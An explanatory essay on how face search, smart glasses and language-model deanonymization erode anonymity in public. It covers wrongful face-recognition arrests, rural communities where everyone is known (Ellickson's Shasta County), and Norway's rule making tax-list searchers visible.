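# Keeping institutions fair when anyone can be identified in public

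## How anonymity in public is being lost, and what institutions can still do

A person has anonymity in public when strangers can see them but cannot tell who they are. People in towns and cities have had it for so long that few think of it as a protection. A stranger on a train could study someone's face for an hour without learning their name, employer or criminal record. On the internet, a made-up username gave much the same protection, since thousands of readers might know a writer's opinions without knowing who the writer was.

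Cheap software is taking away people's anonymity in public. Face search compares one face with a large collection of labelled faces to find a name. Camera glasses let the wearer film other people without holding up a phone. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can analyse what an unnamed person has written and identify the probable author. Linking an unnamed person, account or text to a real identity is called deanonymization. If societies cannot reverse any of this, courts, employers, legislatures and police forces will have to treat people fairly even when they can find out who anybody is.

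### Practical obscurity

Lawyers call the older protection practical obscurity. Information has it when finding it takes more effort than most people will spend. The phrase comes from a 1989 US Supreme Court decision, *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for a businessman's criminal record. Much of the information in such a record was already public somewhere, in a courthouse or a local police station. The Court refused the request anyway, because it saw a great difference between papers scattered across the country and a single computerised summary of them.

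The effort of identifying people also protected them in streets and crowds. Police could always photograph a march, but somebody then had to recognise the people in the prints one by one, so in practice the police learned the names of the organisers and few others. This obscurity stopped the merely curious and anyone who needed to search for thousands of people at once, but not a determined searcher with money.

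On internet forums, the protection was weaker in theory but held up well in practice. Researchers have known for decades that a few facts can single a person out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which zip code, birth date and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans, and other work that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. But those methods needed either structured data or a skilled investigator with hours to spend on one target. Forum posts are unstructured prose, and few of their writers were worth that much of an investigator's time.

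### What identification can do in late 2026

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, filmed themselves walking up to strangers and addressing them by name. They wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which look like ordinary sunglasses but contain a camera. They had connected the glasses to a face-search site, a language model and websites that sell home addresses and phone numbers. They did not release their software, but it combined existing tools, and anyone could buy the glasses.

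The face-search site was PimEyes, where anyone can upload a photograph of a face and search the open web for other pictures of that person. Clearview AI, an American company, sells police forces a similar search over billions of pictures copied from social media and other sites. Both work best on people with many photographs online and may find nothing for someone with none.

Meta, which makes the glasses, came close to building face recognition into them. On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that the phone app for the glasses contained the parts of an unreleased system that Meta called NameTag. The app had been downloaded more than 50 million times and had contained the core parts since as early as January, according to Horne (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*. The system would have compared faces captured by the glasses with faces stored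 on the wearer's phone, and alerted the wearer to a match. It would also have kept pictures of the faces it failed to recognise.

Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, ran the app's face-recognition system on a test photograph and got a notice that it had recognised a person, but found no evidence that the system was active for ordinary users. Meta's spokesperson told WIRED that nothing had shipped to consumers, that the company had made no final decision and that it was not building a central face database. Another executive said the feature "does not exist". One day after the story, Meta released a version of the app without the face-recognition software. WIRED found a few remaining fragments, and Meta did not answer when asked whether it still meant to pursue the idea.

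British police already openly use live face recognition, in which cameras scan people as they walk past and software compares each face with a watchlist. *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…*, published in the newsletter Crow's Nest in November 2026, lists two expansions: Merseyside Police will use live face recognition in Liverpool with Home Office money, and London's Metropolitan Police has begun a trial of phone-based face recognition with 100 officers. The phone version works on one person at a time, so it is closer to an identity check than to a scan of a crowd.

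### What language models did to pseudonyms

Lermen and colleagues tested how well pseudonyms still protect people. They started with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages in their public profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers. They then gave a description of each user to an AI agent, a language model that can search the web on its own, and asked it to identify the person.

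The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), gave a wrong name for 25, and declined to guess for 86. Its precision, the share of the names it offered that were right, was about 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name, including failed attempts.

The test makes the attack look more effective than it would be against people trying to stay anonymous. People who link their account to LinkedIn do not much mind who knows them, and they probably post more about their work than someone who is hiding. Lermen and colleagues concede that these profiles are "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". They argue that the error rate should be similar for harder targets, since a well-calibrated searcher can decline to guess when the evidence is thin. It would, however, find a smaller share of people.

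Other tests in the paper suggest how far it might fall. Anthropic, an AI company, had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and had meant to keep their names out of the data. The team tried 33 of the interviews and judged that the agent had named nine scientists correctly and two wrongly, and had refused or abstained on the other 22. The team had to check the matches by hand and could not be certain of them. In another test, the researchers took people who discuss films on Reddit, split each person's activity into two halves, and tried to match the halves using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of people whose halves had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more.

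The protection a pseudonym gives now depends heavily on how much its owner has written. A person with a handful of dull comments is still hard to find, but one with ten years of posts about their city, job and hobbies usually isn't. Lermen and colleagues found that the models used the same clues a good investigator would, but more cheaply. Making the model reason for longer also improved the results, which suggests that later models will do better.

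Anonymity is not yet completely lost, either online or in the street. NameTag never reached the public. A live camera in Liverpool can identify only the people on its watchlist. Face search fails on some people, and language models still decline to name many writers. But these limits come from cost, coverage or company policy, all of which can change quickly.

### Prevention, and the case for it

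One response is to use bans, consent rules and limits on what anyone may collect to stop the capability from spreading. San Francisco barred its city departments from using face recognition in 2019. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and it lets individuals sue. In November 2026, Crow's Nest noted, a judge allowed a class action against Amazon under that law to go ahead. The European Union's AI Act has, since February 2025, prohibited companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras.

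There is a good argument for putting most of the effort into preventing identification. People cannot replace their faces as they would a stolen password, so a leaked or copied face database does lasting damage. Prevention also acts before other harm occurs. An employer who cannot learn who marched cannot fire anyone for marching, and no court has to work out the employer's motive afterwards. Nor does prevention depend on the restraint of the powerful. Rules on the fair use of identification rely on governments to enforce them, and a government may be the one identifying people, as protesters in China have found.

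The NameTag case is some evidence that pressure works. More than 70 advocacy organisations had urged Meta to drop its plans before the code came to light (PetaPixel, *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App*, 2026), and Meta removed the code within a day of its exposure. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the removal to the same events. Meta has not explained its decision, so the link to the exposure is likely but not proven.

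The lesson may not apply beyond Meta, which sells a product under its own name and has to worry about regulators on several continents. Buchodi matched the app's three face models to open-source designs, which a small developer with no reputation to lose could also use. Text is even harder to protect. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk access to user data and watch for automated copying, and that AI companies monitor for misuse. They are pessimistic about the companies' chances of spotting it, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise or compare documents. Limits on copying also can't protect data that has already been copied.

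Bans also prevent helpful uses. The same software that helps a stalker could tell a blind person who has just walked into the room. WIRED asked Meta whether it was building NameTag for blind or low-vision users, and Meta would not say.

### Adaptation

The other response takes the capability as given and tries to reduce the harm it does. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws this contrast for AI in general. It defines capability-modifying interventions as measures that affect which systems exist and who can get them. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. The paper compares this to climate policy, in which countries cut emissions and also prepare for the warming that will happen anyway. It also gives the example of Britain, where speed limits and safety campaigns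 helped reduce pedestrian deaths while cars stayed on the road.

Bernardi and colleagues describe a chain in which a capability is developed, spreads and is used, causing a first harm and then wider damage. Adaptation can break this chain at three places. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence stops the use from succeeding, and remedy limits the damage after the harm has happened. Their worked examples concern election manipulation, cyberattacks and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but the scheme also fits identification fairly well. Fining a company that looks up job applicants' faces would be avoidance. Sealing a criminal record, so that the search turns up only a name, would be defence. A court order that gives a sacked worker the job back would be remedy.

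Bernardi and colleagues' main argument for adaptation is that as capabilities get cheaper, more and smaller groups can build a given system. Eventually, controlling it would mean supervising very large numbers of people, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Deanonymization has already moved far in this direction, since it costs a few dollars a name.

Critics of face recognition have reason to be wary of arguments for adaptation, which can sound like surrender and would suit a company that wants to sell face-recognition glasses. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on the technology, not a replacement. For example, a consent rule reduces the number of people whom anyone can identify, while a law against punishing protesters protects those who are identified anyway. A limit on how long police may keep camera footage does some of both, because it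 restricts collection and reduces the harm of any later search.

### Four steps and two tests

Identification alone rarely hurts anyone. The harm comes when somebody identifies a person, links them to a record, judges them by it and acts on the judgment. Suppose a manager sees a photograph of a demonstration in which one face looks like a job applicant's. The manager confirms the name with a face search, then uses it to find an old conviction for shoplifting. The manager decides that the applicant is dishonest and withdraws the offer.

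A safeguard can work at any of these steps. A ban on face search would have stopped the manager at the start, and sealing the record would have kept the manager from finding it by name. A use limit, a rule that lets information exist but forbids using it for a given decision, could have barred the manager from considering an old conviction. A right to appeal would have allowed someone else to undo the result. If the first safeguard is lost, the other three can still work, but more depends on them.

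The remaining safeguards can be judged by whether people can still dissent and start again. Dissent means being able to march, complain about an employer or criticise an official without retaliation, which is punishment for speech, protest or a complaint that the law or a shared norm protects. Starting again means being able to find work, credit or a home after a conviction, a debt or a public mistake. People might still be able to do both even if they are thoroughly identifiable.

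Counting punishments is not enough to show whether dissent is protected. People who fear being watched may give up lawful activity before anyone punishes them, which lawyers call a chilling effect. A country with no reprisals might have excellent protections or nobody left who dares to protest, so the evidence must also include whether people continue to protest and take part in other lawful activity.

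### When the match is wrong

All of this assumes that the name is correct, and often it isn't, partly because so few of the people scanned are wanted. In an invented example, police cameras scan 100,000 faces at a railway station, and five of them belong to wanted people. The software detects 80% of the wanted people, so it raises four true alerts. It makes only one false match for every 10,000 faces, but because nearly all of the 100,000 people are innocent, it also raises about ten false alerts, which means that about ten of the 14 people it flags are innocent.

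An alert is less likely to be correct when the people police are looking for are rarer, even if the software is just as good. If 50 wanted people had walked through the same station, the same system would have produced 40 true alerts and still about ten false ones, so about four in five alerts would have been correct. Police can make the software stricter to reduce false alerts, but it will then miss more of the people they want.

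Detectives often use face search the other way round, searching millions of photographs to put a name to one image from a security camera. At the error rate of the invented example, a search through ten million photographs would turn up about a thousand wrong candidates, ranked by how closely they resemble the suspect. Whoever comes top will look like the suspect, guilty or not. If police then put that person's picture in a photo line-up, a witness may well choose it because of the same resemblance, which would seem to confirm the match but add very little evidence.

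Wrongful arrests in the United States follow this pattern closely. Robert Williams spent 30 hours in a Detroit jail over watches stolen from a shop. His lawyers' *First Amended Complaint* (ACLU, 2024) describes poorly lit footage in which a hat obscured the thief's face. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, partly on the basis of face recognition, and she spent 10 hours in jail. Robert Dillon's lawyers say in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) that police tied him to a crime in a city he had never visited, more than 300 miles from his home, and that the false match had tainted the photo line-up. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, according to Ratanpal's *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*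 (2026). Several of these accounts come from people suing the police, and the courts have not tested all of them.

CBS News reported over a dozen wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in recent years in *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represents some of the plaintiffs, has documented at least 15, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). The true number is probably higher, since an arrested person may never learn that a face search came first.

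A wrong match can also leave a record behind. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, follows an innocent 38-year-old man in the Jacksonville area who lost $45,000 and, for a time, contact with his daughter. A judge ordered the case expunged from his record, but the police report remained.

Many places already have a use limit meant to prevent this. Under a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), a face-recognition result does not by itself establish probable cause, the level of evidence police need for an arrest. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) groups existing state limits into types, including rules about probable cause and rules that reserve face search for serious or violent crimes. Jones proposes going further by requiring police to get a warrant for the search. The difficulty arises when an officer ignores the rule.

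In November 2026, a federal court in Kentucky considered whether police can arrest someone on the basis of a face match alone. Alain Vizcay Osorio had been jailed on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank at the time. He sued Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence Police Department, alleging that Kilmer had relied only on a face match even though department policy treated matches as leads. Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), he held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from many lawsuits, at this stage.

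This is an early ruling. Kilmer denies wrongdoing, and nobody has yet proved the facts at trial. American courts also disagree on such cases, and a judge dismissed Woodruff's suit in 2025 (Michigan Public, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*, 2025). But Meredith's decision gives officers a personal reason to follow a rule that until now had mostly been a matter of department policy.

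Better software and stricter rules on evidence should reduce wrongful arrests, but they do not protect people whom the software identifies correctly. Federal agents in Maine have identified people who came to observe immigration arrests, and an employer may find someone's genuine conviction from ten years ago. Greater accuracy makes these people easier to find, so their protection has to come from limits on what an agency or employer may do with a name it already has.

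## A rural county where everyone is known: Shasta County, California

Some communities have never had public anonymity. In a sparsely populated farming district, people know their neighbours by name, and often know about their families, debts and quarrels. Such places give some idea of how people treat each other when nobody can go unrecognised, though a village differs from a city full of cameras.

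The law professor Robert Ellickson described in *Of Coase and Cattle* (1986) how neighbours in a rural part of Shasta County, in northern California, dealt with stray cattle. The article became part of his 1991 book *Order Without Law*, which started a line of research on informal rules. He interviewed 73 people, most of them in the summer of 1982. Of these, 28 owned land in the hills northeast of Redding. They were 11 cattle ranchers, four farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small plots that mostly belonged to retirees and people from the cities. The other interviewees included judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials.

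Ellickson had gone there to test the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining cost nothing, neighbours would end up with the same arrangement whichever of them the law held responsible for damage. Shasta County suited the test because it had changed the rule in some areas. A cattle owner was generally not liable when his animals wandered onto unfenced land on "open range", but he was liable on "closed range". Ellickson found that the rule made no difference to how neighbours settled their disputes because they hardly used the law at all, not because they bargained around it.

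### Settling up without lawyers

Nearly everyone Ellickson met agreed that an owner is responsible for his animals, whatever the legal status of the range. When cattle strayed, the landowner phoned their owner and helped to round them up. The owner was expected to come quickly, apologise and say thanks. People put up with small losses. A rancher who found someone else's cow in his herd might feed it for months until the next roundup, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100. The largest ranchers said they had never charged anyone for this, or been charged.

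If the same neighbour's cattle kept coming back, people began to keep count. Ellickson calls this a mental account, a rough running tally of who owes whom. It covered everything the neighbours did together, including water supply, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so a debt over cattle could cancel out a favour over water. Some people liked being owed. When a rancher named Frank Ellis let his cattle eat several tons of Larry Brennan's hay, worth $300 to $500, Ellis told Brennan to come and take some from his barn. Brennan declined, partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt. (Most of the names are pseudonyms.)

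A neighbour who let his account fall too far behind faced increasingly severe penalties, starting with gossip. One resident deliberately spread word that a cattleman had been rude when collecting his strays, and got an apology. If gossip failed, people felt entitled to drive the cattle somewhere very inconvenient for their owner, or to threaten to kill the cattle. Six landowners volunteered that they had made such threats, and Ellickson learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, which is a crime in California. After self-help, the next steps were to complain to county officials, then ask for money, and finally sue.

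Judging by court records and what clerks said, in most years nobody in Shasta County sued over trespassing livestock. A former county supervisor said, "Being good neighbors means no lawsuits." An adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember any of them claiming for trespass damage in 20 years. Neighbours thought even an offer of cash was too cold, so if your goat ate someone's tomatoes, you helped to replant them.

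### Heinz against Ellis

One of the few disputes to reach a court began in 1979. Doug Heinz, a craftsman from southern California, had moved to a 20-acre ranchette the year before and kept a few animals there. Ellis, who ran the largest cattle business in the area, lived about a mile away. He refused to be interviewed, so this account comes mainly from Heinz, other neighbours and public records.

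Three or four times that year, Ellis's cattle broke through or jumped Heinz's fence. Heinz did the neighbourly thing and phoned Ellis, who sent men to remove them. The men chased the cows until they were tired enough to lead out, and damaged the fence without repairing it. Then, one snowy day, Ellis's workers dropped hay for 200 cattle in Heinz's driveway, and the herd frightened his small children. Heinz bought a shotgun and called the sheriff. The next time cattle broke in, he kept three of them for three months without telling Ellis.

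When Ellis asked for the animals back, Heinz agreed on condition that Ellis pay for their feed. "You know I'm good for it," Ellis replied. Heinz released them and sent a bill, which Ellis refused to pay. In January 1981 Heinz sued for $750. Eight days later Ellis sued him for $11,500, alleging that Heinz had shot two of his cows, which Heinz denied. They settled that December, when Ellis's insurer paid Heinz $300 plus $100 towards his legal fees.

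By then Heinz had turned to politics, and he collected 42 signatures on a petition to close the range. A neighbour's petition against the change collected 146. At the hearing in February 1982, even Heinz's allies complained only of "one rancher", and the county board unanimously rejected his petition. Heinz and Ellis both left the area within a few months. Ellis had put up three miles of fence along the road under pressure from the local supervisor, and as he left he ordered his workers to destroy it.

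Gossip had no effect on Ellis. Ranchette owners saw that he did not care what they thought, so they reported him to the directors of the county cattlemen's association, hoping that he would care about his standing with other ranchers, but he didn't. Ellis had been in the county for about nine years, but the association's president said that informal pressure would not work because he had not been there very long.

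### Why people could forgive

Three things made it easier for Shasta's neighbours to let a wrong go. They expected to deal with each other for decades, so a later favour could make up for a loss this year. They also knew each other well enough to weigh a wrong against past help, since a rancher whose fence failed might also have helped at the last brush fire. And they all watched each other. Almost everyone owned animals that might stray, even if only a dog, and anybody who spread gossip could become its subject.

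Ellickson sought out people who had owned cattle, suffered trespasses or fought over the range, and he concedes that cooperative people were probably overrepresented. People also tend to describe themselves as good neighbours. The court files support his claim that residents avoided lawsuits, but the evidence on gossip is thinner. In *Beastly Neighbors*, a 1993 review of the book, the anthropologist Barbara Yngvesson points out that the gossip evidence rests on general remarks and on people's reports of their own behaviour.

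Ellickson's theory applies to close-knit groups, where members have power over one another and news travels easily. Yngvesson's larger objection is that Shasta County was not such a group, because ranchette owners had arrived recently, had few ties to officials and could not easily win over the cattlemen. Heinz's failed petition fits her account. Ellickson would reply that neither Heinz nor Ellis had absorbed local ways, which is how other residents saw them. But that reply also supports Yngvesson's point, since a system that works only for people who already belong offers little to a newcomer.

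Even among people who belonged, the wrongs forgiven were small, such as cattle eating a neighbour's grass. Ellickson did not study whether residents forgave more serious wrongs, for example by hiring a man with a conviction. Order also depended partly on cattle owners' fear that someone might shoot or poison their stock. The victim of a trespass decided on the punishment, and the person punished had nowhere to appeal.

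### The cost to people who need help

A rancher can restore his good name by mending his fence, but someone with HIV, an addiction or a mental illness has no similar way to restore theirs and may try to keep the neighbours from finding out.

Mee, Rice and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of HIV status on the distance traveled to health facilities*, compared how far patients with and without HIV travelled for care. They linked clinic records to household data for 9,844 patients in rural South Africa, where seven clinics treated HIV as well as conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. Among patients with HIV, 12.7% used a clinic more than 5 km further away than the nearest one, against 3.2% of the others. After adjustment for age, sex, wealth and other differences, patients with HIV were 2.78 times as likely to travel that far (95% confidence interval 2.23 to 3.48). Those who travelled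 further were no more likely to be late for appointments.

The researchers had no direct evidence of why patients travelled. They inferred that patients wanted anonymity, but noted that some may have expected better care elsewhere. The figures also leave out anyone who avoided treatment altogether, which would be the worst effect of being known.

Interviews elsewhere support the inference about motive. *Stigma-driven bypassing of ART services in Northern Ghana* quotes a woman who took an hour's bus ride for her HIV medicine because treatment near home would have damaged her work and social life. In *Dimensions of HIV-related stigma in rural communities in Kenya and Uganda*, a health worker describes a patient who feared going to her clinic because a relative worked there and would tell the village. Patients may worry about staff as much as about neighbours. *Fear of stigma from health professionals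 and family/neighbours and healthcare avoidance* surveyed 583 people with HIV in Morocco, though not specifically in rural areas. About half had avoided health services for fear of stigma, and most of these feared health workers, either alone or along with family and neighbours.

People hide mental illness in similar ways. One man interviewed in rural Australia for *This Bloke Who Helps Me With My Tractor* would not use the local doctor or pharmacy because he knew people who worked there. Police, paramedics and other emergency workers in *Mental Health of First Responders in Rural Australia* had tried services in nearby towns because they often knew the local clinicians personally. Health workers interviewed for *Rural suicide in Newfoundland and Labrador* thought the lack of anonymity kept people from getting help and so added to the risk of suicide.

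The difference between country and city is easy to overstate. Danon, Dunn and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing rural populations’ barriers to mental healthcare*, surveyed 351 American adults with mental health conditions. Discomfort, for example over privacy or not being understood, had made it hard for 10% of rural respondents and 13% of the others to get care in the past year. A larger share of rural respondents, 17%, had trouble with transport or distance. The survey recruited only people who had shown some interest in treatment, so it would have missed those too worried to try. Still, it gives no sign that a lack of privacy puts off rural patients in general more than others, and it probably affects mainly people with the most stigmatised conditions.

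For *The "goldfish bowl"*, Bardwell, Mansoor and colleagues (2022) interviewed 27 people who use illegal drugs in a coastal region of British Columbia with about 21,000 inhabitants. One said that their family had learned of an overdose through a health worker. Another described a pharmacy that served people collecting addiction medicines at a separate counter, where everyone could see what they had come for. Shops had asked one person to leave, and some participants avoided public places as far as they could. One participant found that people assumed the worst about visits to friends who sold drugs, though the participant was not using any at the time.

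Interviews cannot show how common such treatment is or how much of it would also happen in a city. A larger American study, *The relationship between felt stigma and non-fatal overdose among rural people*, found that rural drug users who felt more stigma were more likely to have overdosed in the previous 30 days. The study measured both at a single point in time, so the overdose may have caused the stigma. Trust can grow, however. In *Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis Barriers, Facilitators and Unmet Need Among Rural People*, clients of rural syringe programmes said they had worried at first about privacy and the police, but that these worries faded. The study did not interview clients who never came back.

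### Rules for professionals who know everyone

A doctor in a small town cannot treat only strangers, because the doctor will meet patients at church and in the shops, and may be related to a few. The rules therefore allow professionals to know people in several ways, and govern how they handle those relationships.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires psychologists to avoid a second relationship with a client, such as a friendship or a business deal, if it could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment or harm the client. The code does not consider other overlapping relationships unethical. A psychologist may treat the woman who runs the only garage in town, but probably should not treat a business partner. Psychologists must also protect confidential information, however they know the client.

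Judges have a stricter duty, since a biased ruling can take away someone's liberty. American federal law requires a judge to step aside whenever a reasonable person might question the judge's impartiality, and always when a close relative is a party. In some cases the judge can instead disclose the connection and stay on if the parties agree. Under the rule of necessity, a judge with a conflict may hear a case if no other judge could. The Supreme Court relied on this rule in 1980 to decide a dispute over federal judges' own pay.

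These duties apply at the last two of the four steps, judging and acting, because the professional has already identified the person and often knows the record. They also place the burden on whoever holds the power, so a judge has to withdraw and a patient does not have to move to another town. Some staff go beyond the formal rules. Nurses and other clinicians in *How Do Australian Health Professionals Working in a Rural Emergency Department* took steps to keep mental health patients out of sight of people who might recognise them.

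The rules sometimes fail, as the leaked overdose in British Columbia suggests. *Barriers to Providing Optimal Care in Idaho* cites a national survey in which rural physicians were more likely than urban ones to admit having revealed a patient's information to someone unauthorised, by accident or on purpose. Yet health workers in Idaho rated confidentiality the least serious of the barriers to good care they were asked about, though patients might have rated it differently.

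### From the village to the city

A city where software can identify anyone would differ from a village, first because AI identification is usually one-sided. Heinz knew whose cattle were in his field and where their owner lived. But a person whose face a stranger has looked up may never find out that it happened or who did it, and so cannot complain, explain or retaliate, and gossip cannot restrain a watcher nobody can identify. Some laws try to make the watcher visible again. Norway, for example, lets people see who has looked up their tax records. Mutual visibility gives little protection, however, when one side has most of the power, which is why tenants in places ruled by landlords needed a secret ballot.

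A name search may also return a theft conviction without the context a neighbour might have, such as that the thief was 19 and has since spent years caring for his mother. Language models could add many details from the person's old posts, but these would not necessarily make the reader more forgiving. Shasta's ranchers had a reason to weigh a neighbour's good conduct against the bad, because they would need each other next year. An employer with 200 applicants has less reason to, since they can reject one and never deal with that person again.

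Losing the ability to escape may matter most. Rural people have long coped with being known by going places where they weren't known. The South African patients went to another clinic, Australian paramedics tried the next town, and Heinz moved to Redding. Villages could be so unforgiving partly because people could leave. Face search works just as well in the next town, and if anyone can find a person's record by name, people there can read it before that person arrives.

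Running accounts and gossip stop working under these changes, because they depend on people who will meet again and can see each other. Tolerance of small wrongs can continue, but only if somebody makes it a rule. For example, a law that seals old convictions makes an employer overlook what a neighbour might have overlooked anyway.

The practice of escalating in steps is easier to copy. In Shasta County, people first responded to a problem with a phone call, which gave the other person a chance to put things right before anyone took harsher action. Similarly, American law already requires employers who buy a background report to give the applicant a copy before rejecting them because of it. The rule does not apply to employers who do the search themselves.

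The professional duties remain the most effective, because they never relied on anonymity or friendly relations and they apply to known people who can lose a licence or an office. A psychologist who recognises a client through camera glasses has the same duty of confidentiality as one who recognises the client at church. But most of the people who could use face search, including shopkeepers, landlords and hiring managers, have no such duties. Legislatures could impose them, but enforcing them would require a way to check who had searched for whom.

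## Norway and Sweden: public records that anyone can search

Norwegian residents can look up each other's income, wealth and tax on the tax agency's website. Since 2014 they have also been able to see who looked them up, though only for these records. Sweden has long let anyone read criminal court judgments, which are more damaging, and companies there sell searches of them by name. Both countries opened these records well before the internet existed, when finding a particular person's entry usually took some effort.

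### Tax lists, from paper to phone

Norway makes the main figures from tax returns public in yearly lists of residents' taxable income, net worth and tax paid. Paper catalogues of these figures used to circulate widely in some municipalities, but elsewhere people generally had to ask at a public office. In 2001 the lists went online, and anyone with an internet connection could look up a neighbour in seconds.

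News sites linked to the lists to attract readers, and developers built apps with the data. A spokesman for the Taxpayers' Association told the news site The Local that one app showed the wealth of a street's residents as the user drove down it, and another showed the wealth of the user's Facebook contacts. Norwegian media reported that pupils were teasing classmates about their parents' incomes, and that police had arrested burglars carrying their victims' tax data. Svein Kristensen, then the national tax director, grew tired of the yearly "media circus". He proposed opening the lists for only three weeks a year and ending online searches by name, according to NewsInEnglish.no.

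### What open incomes changed

One argument for publishing tax data is that people will cheat less if their neighbours can see what they declare. Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen (2015), in *Taxes on the Internet*, tested this by comparing places where paper catalogues of the data had already circulated with places where they had not. The website made incomes much easier to see in places without a catalogue, but changed little where neighbours could already read each other's figures. If exposure discourages cheating, reported income should have risen more in the places without a catalogue.

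Reported income did rise, by about 3% on average among business owners. They are the natural group to study because they can hide income more easily than employees, whose employers report their wages to the tax agency. The estimate assumes that business incomes would otherwise have grown at similar rates in both kinds of place being compared. The effect is modest, but the state achieved it without extra audits.

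Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, found that putting the lists online in 2001 widened the gap in well-being between richer and poorer Norwegians. He used surveys from 1985 to 2013 that asked people how happy they were and how satisfied with their lives. Richer people were already happier before 2001, but afterwards the gap in happiness grew by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%. To rule out other causes, he also compared people with better and worse internet access, since someone who was offline could not easily look anyone up.

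These percentages describe the gap, not anyone's level of happiness. If richer people had scored half a point above poorer people on some scale, a 29% rise would put them about 0.65 points above. The gap could have grown because richer people felt better about their position, poorer people felt worse about theirs, or both. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Perez-Truglia explained the effect by people's concern for how they see themselves and how others see them. This can happen without any employer or landlord acting on the information, so a rule against misusing tax data would not prevent it.

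### The rule that made searchers visible

In 2014 Norway's tax agency, Skatteetaten, ended anonymous searching. Users must now log in and be at least 16, and the law requires the agency to keep a log of searches, according to its page *Search the tax lists*. Taxpayers can log in to see who has looked them up. When the rule was new, they saw the searcher's name, postal address and date of birth, NewsInEnglish.no reported.

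By nine o'clock on the first morning under the rule, the agency had counted 80,177 searches, against 726,661 at the same time a year earlier, according to NewsInEnglish.no. The annual total fell from 17 million in 2013 to just over 2 million in the first year under the rule. Other reports count slightly different periods but also show a drop of around 90%. Searches remained low in 2018, when the agency counted 1.6 million, according to The Local's *How much tax are people paying in Norway* (2019).

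The number of searches fell much more than the number of people searching. Norwegian First News (2016), a blog, repeated agency figures of 16.5 million searches by nearly 927,000 users in 2012, and just over 1.5 million by 470,000 users in the year to October 2016. Searches per user fell from about 18 to about three. The 2012 figures already count logins, so having to log in cannot explain most of the fall. The more likely cause is that people could now see the names of those who had looked them up.

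An official at the agency said that many people now hesitated to search out of pure curiosity. Research on the searches supports her. *Public disclosure of tax information* (2022), a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, analysed about one million searches from 2014 and 2015 and concluded that most came from people comparing themselves with others, while few seemed to be looking for tax cheats. So even under the new rule, people searched mostly out of curiosity, and they presumably did so much more when nobody could see who was searching.

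The paper also found no evidence that people declared more income after discovering that someone had looked them up. This is compatible with the 3% rise after 2001. A business owner may declare honestly because anyone *could* look, and so have no reason to change anything when somebody does. The discussion paper likewise argues that disclosure may deter evasion even if hardly anyone searches in order to catch evaders.

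The rule does not let businesses see who searches for them, and newspapers still get the lists, so anyone can read about a shipping heir's fortune without leaving a trace. NewsInEnglish.no's *Tax lists still set off media frenzy* reports that one year the business daily *Dagens Næringsliv* started publishing figures the night before the official release, and the agency brought the release forward by four hours. The rule mostly protects ordinary people from their acquaintances and leaves the very rich in public view, which many Norwegians would probably consider right.

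Perez-Truglia's surveys end in 2013, so they cannot show whether the happiness gap narrowed once searching became visible. He thinks the rule might reduce snooping while preserving the benefits of openness. He told the American Economic Association that transparency is not all or nothing, because governments can disclose the same information in many ways.

### Reciprocal transparency

The science-fiction writer and physicist David Brin argued for this kind of arrangement in his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*. He expected cameras and databases to spread regardless of the law, and thought privacy laws would mostly bind ordinary people while governments, companies and the rich kept watching in secret. He asked readers to imagine two cities with cameras on every street. In one, only police headquarters receives the pictures. In the other, any citizen can watch any camera, including those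 inside police headquarters. Brin preferred the second city, where the police would have to behave as if the public were watching.

Brin's principle is reciprocal transparency, under which those who watch must be as visible as those they watch. He thought it would even preserve some privacy. Diners in a restaurant could stare at the next table, for example, but they rarely do because someone would catch them. The Norwegian tax lists are an unusually good test of this idea, and they support it. Most of the searching stopped once people could be caught doing it.

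The security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in a 2008 essay for *Wired* that equal information does not produce equal power. If a police officer demands to see your identification, reading the officer's badge in return helps you very little, because the officer has the power to arrest you. Brin replied that the powerful were the people he most wanted to expose. Some American laws now share this aim, such as those that forbid officers to hide their faces behind masks. But knowing an officer's name is useful only if a court or an employer will act on a complaint.

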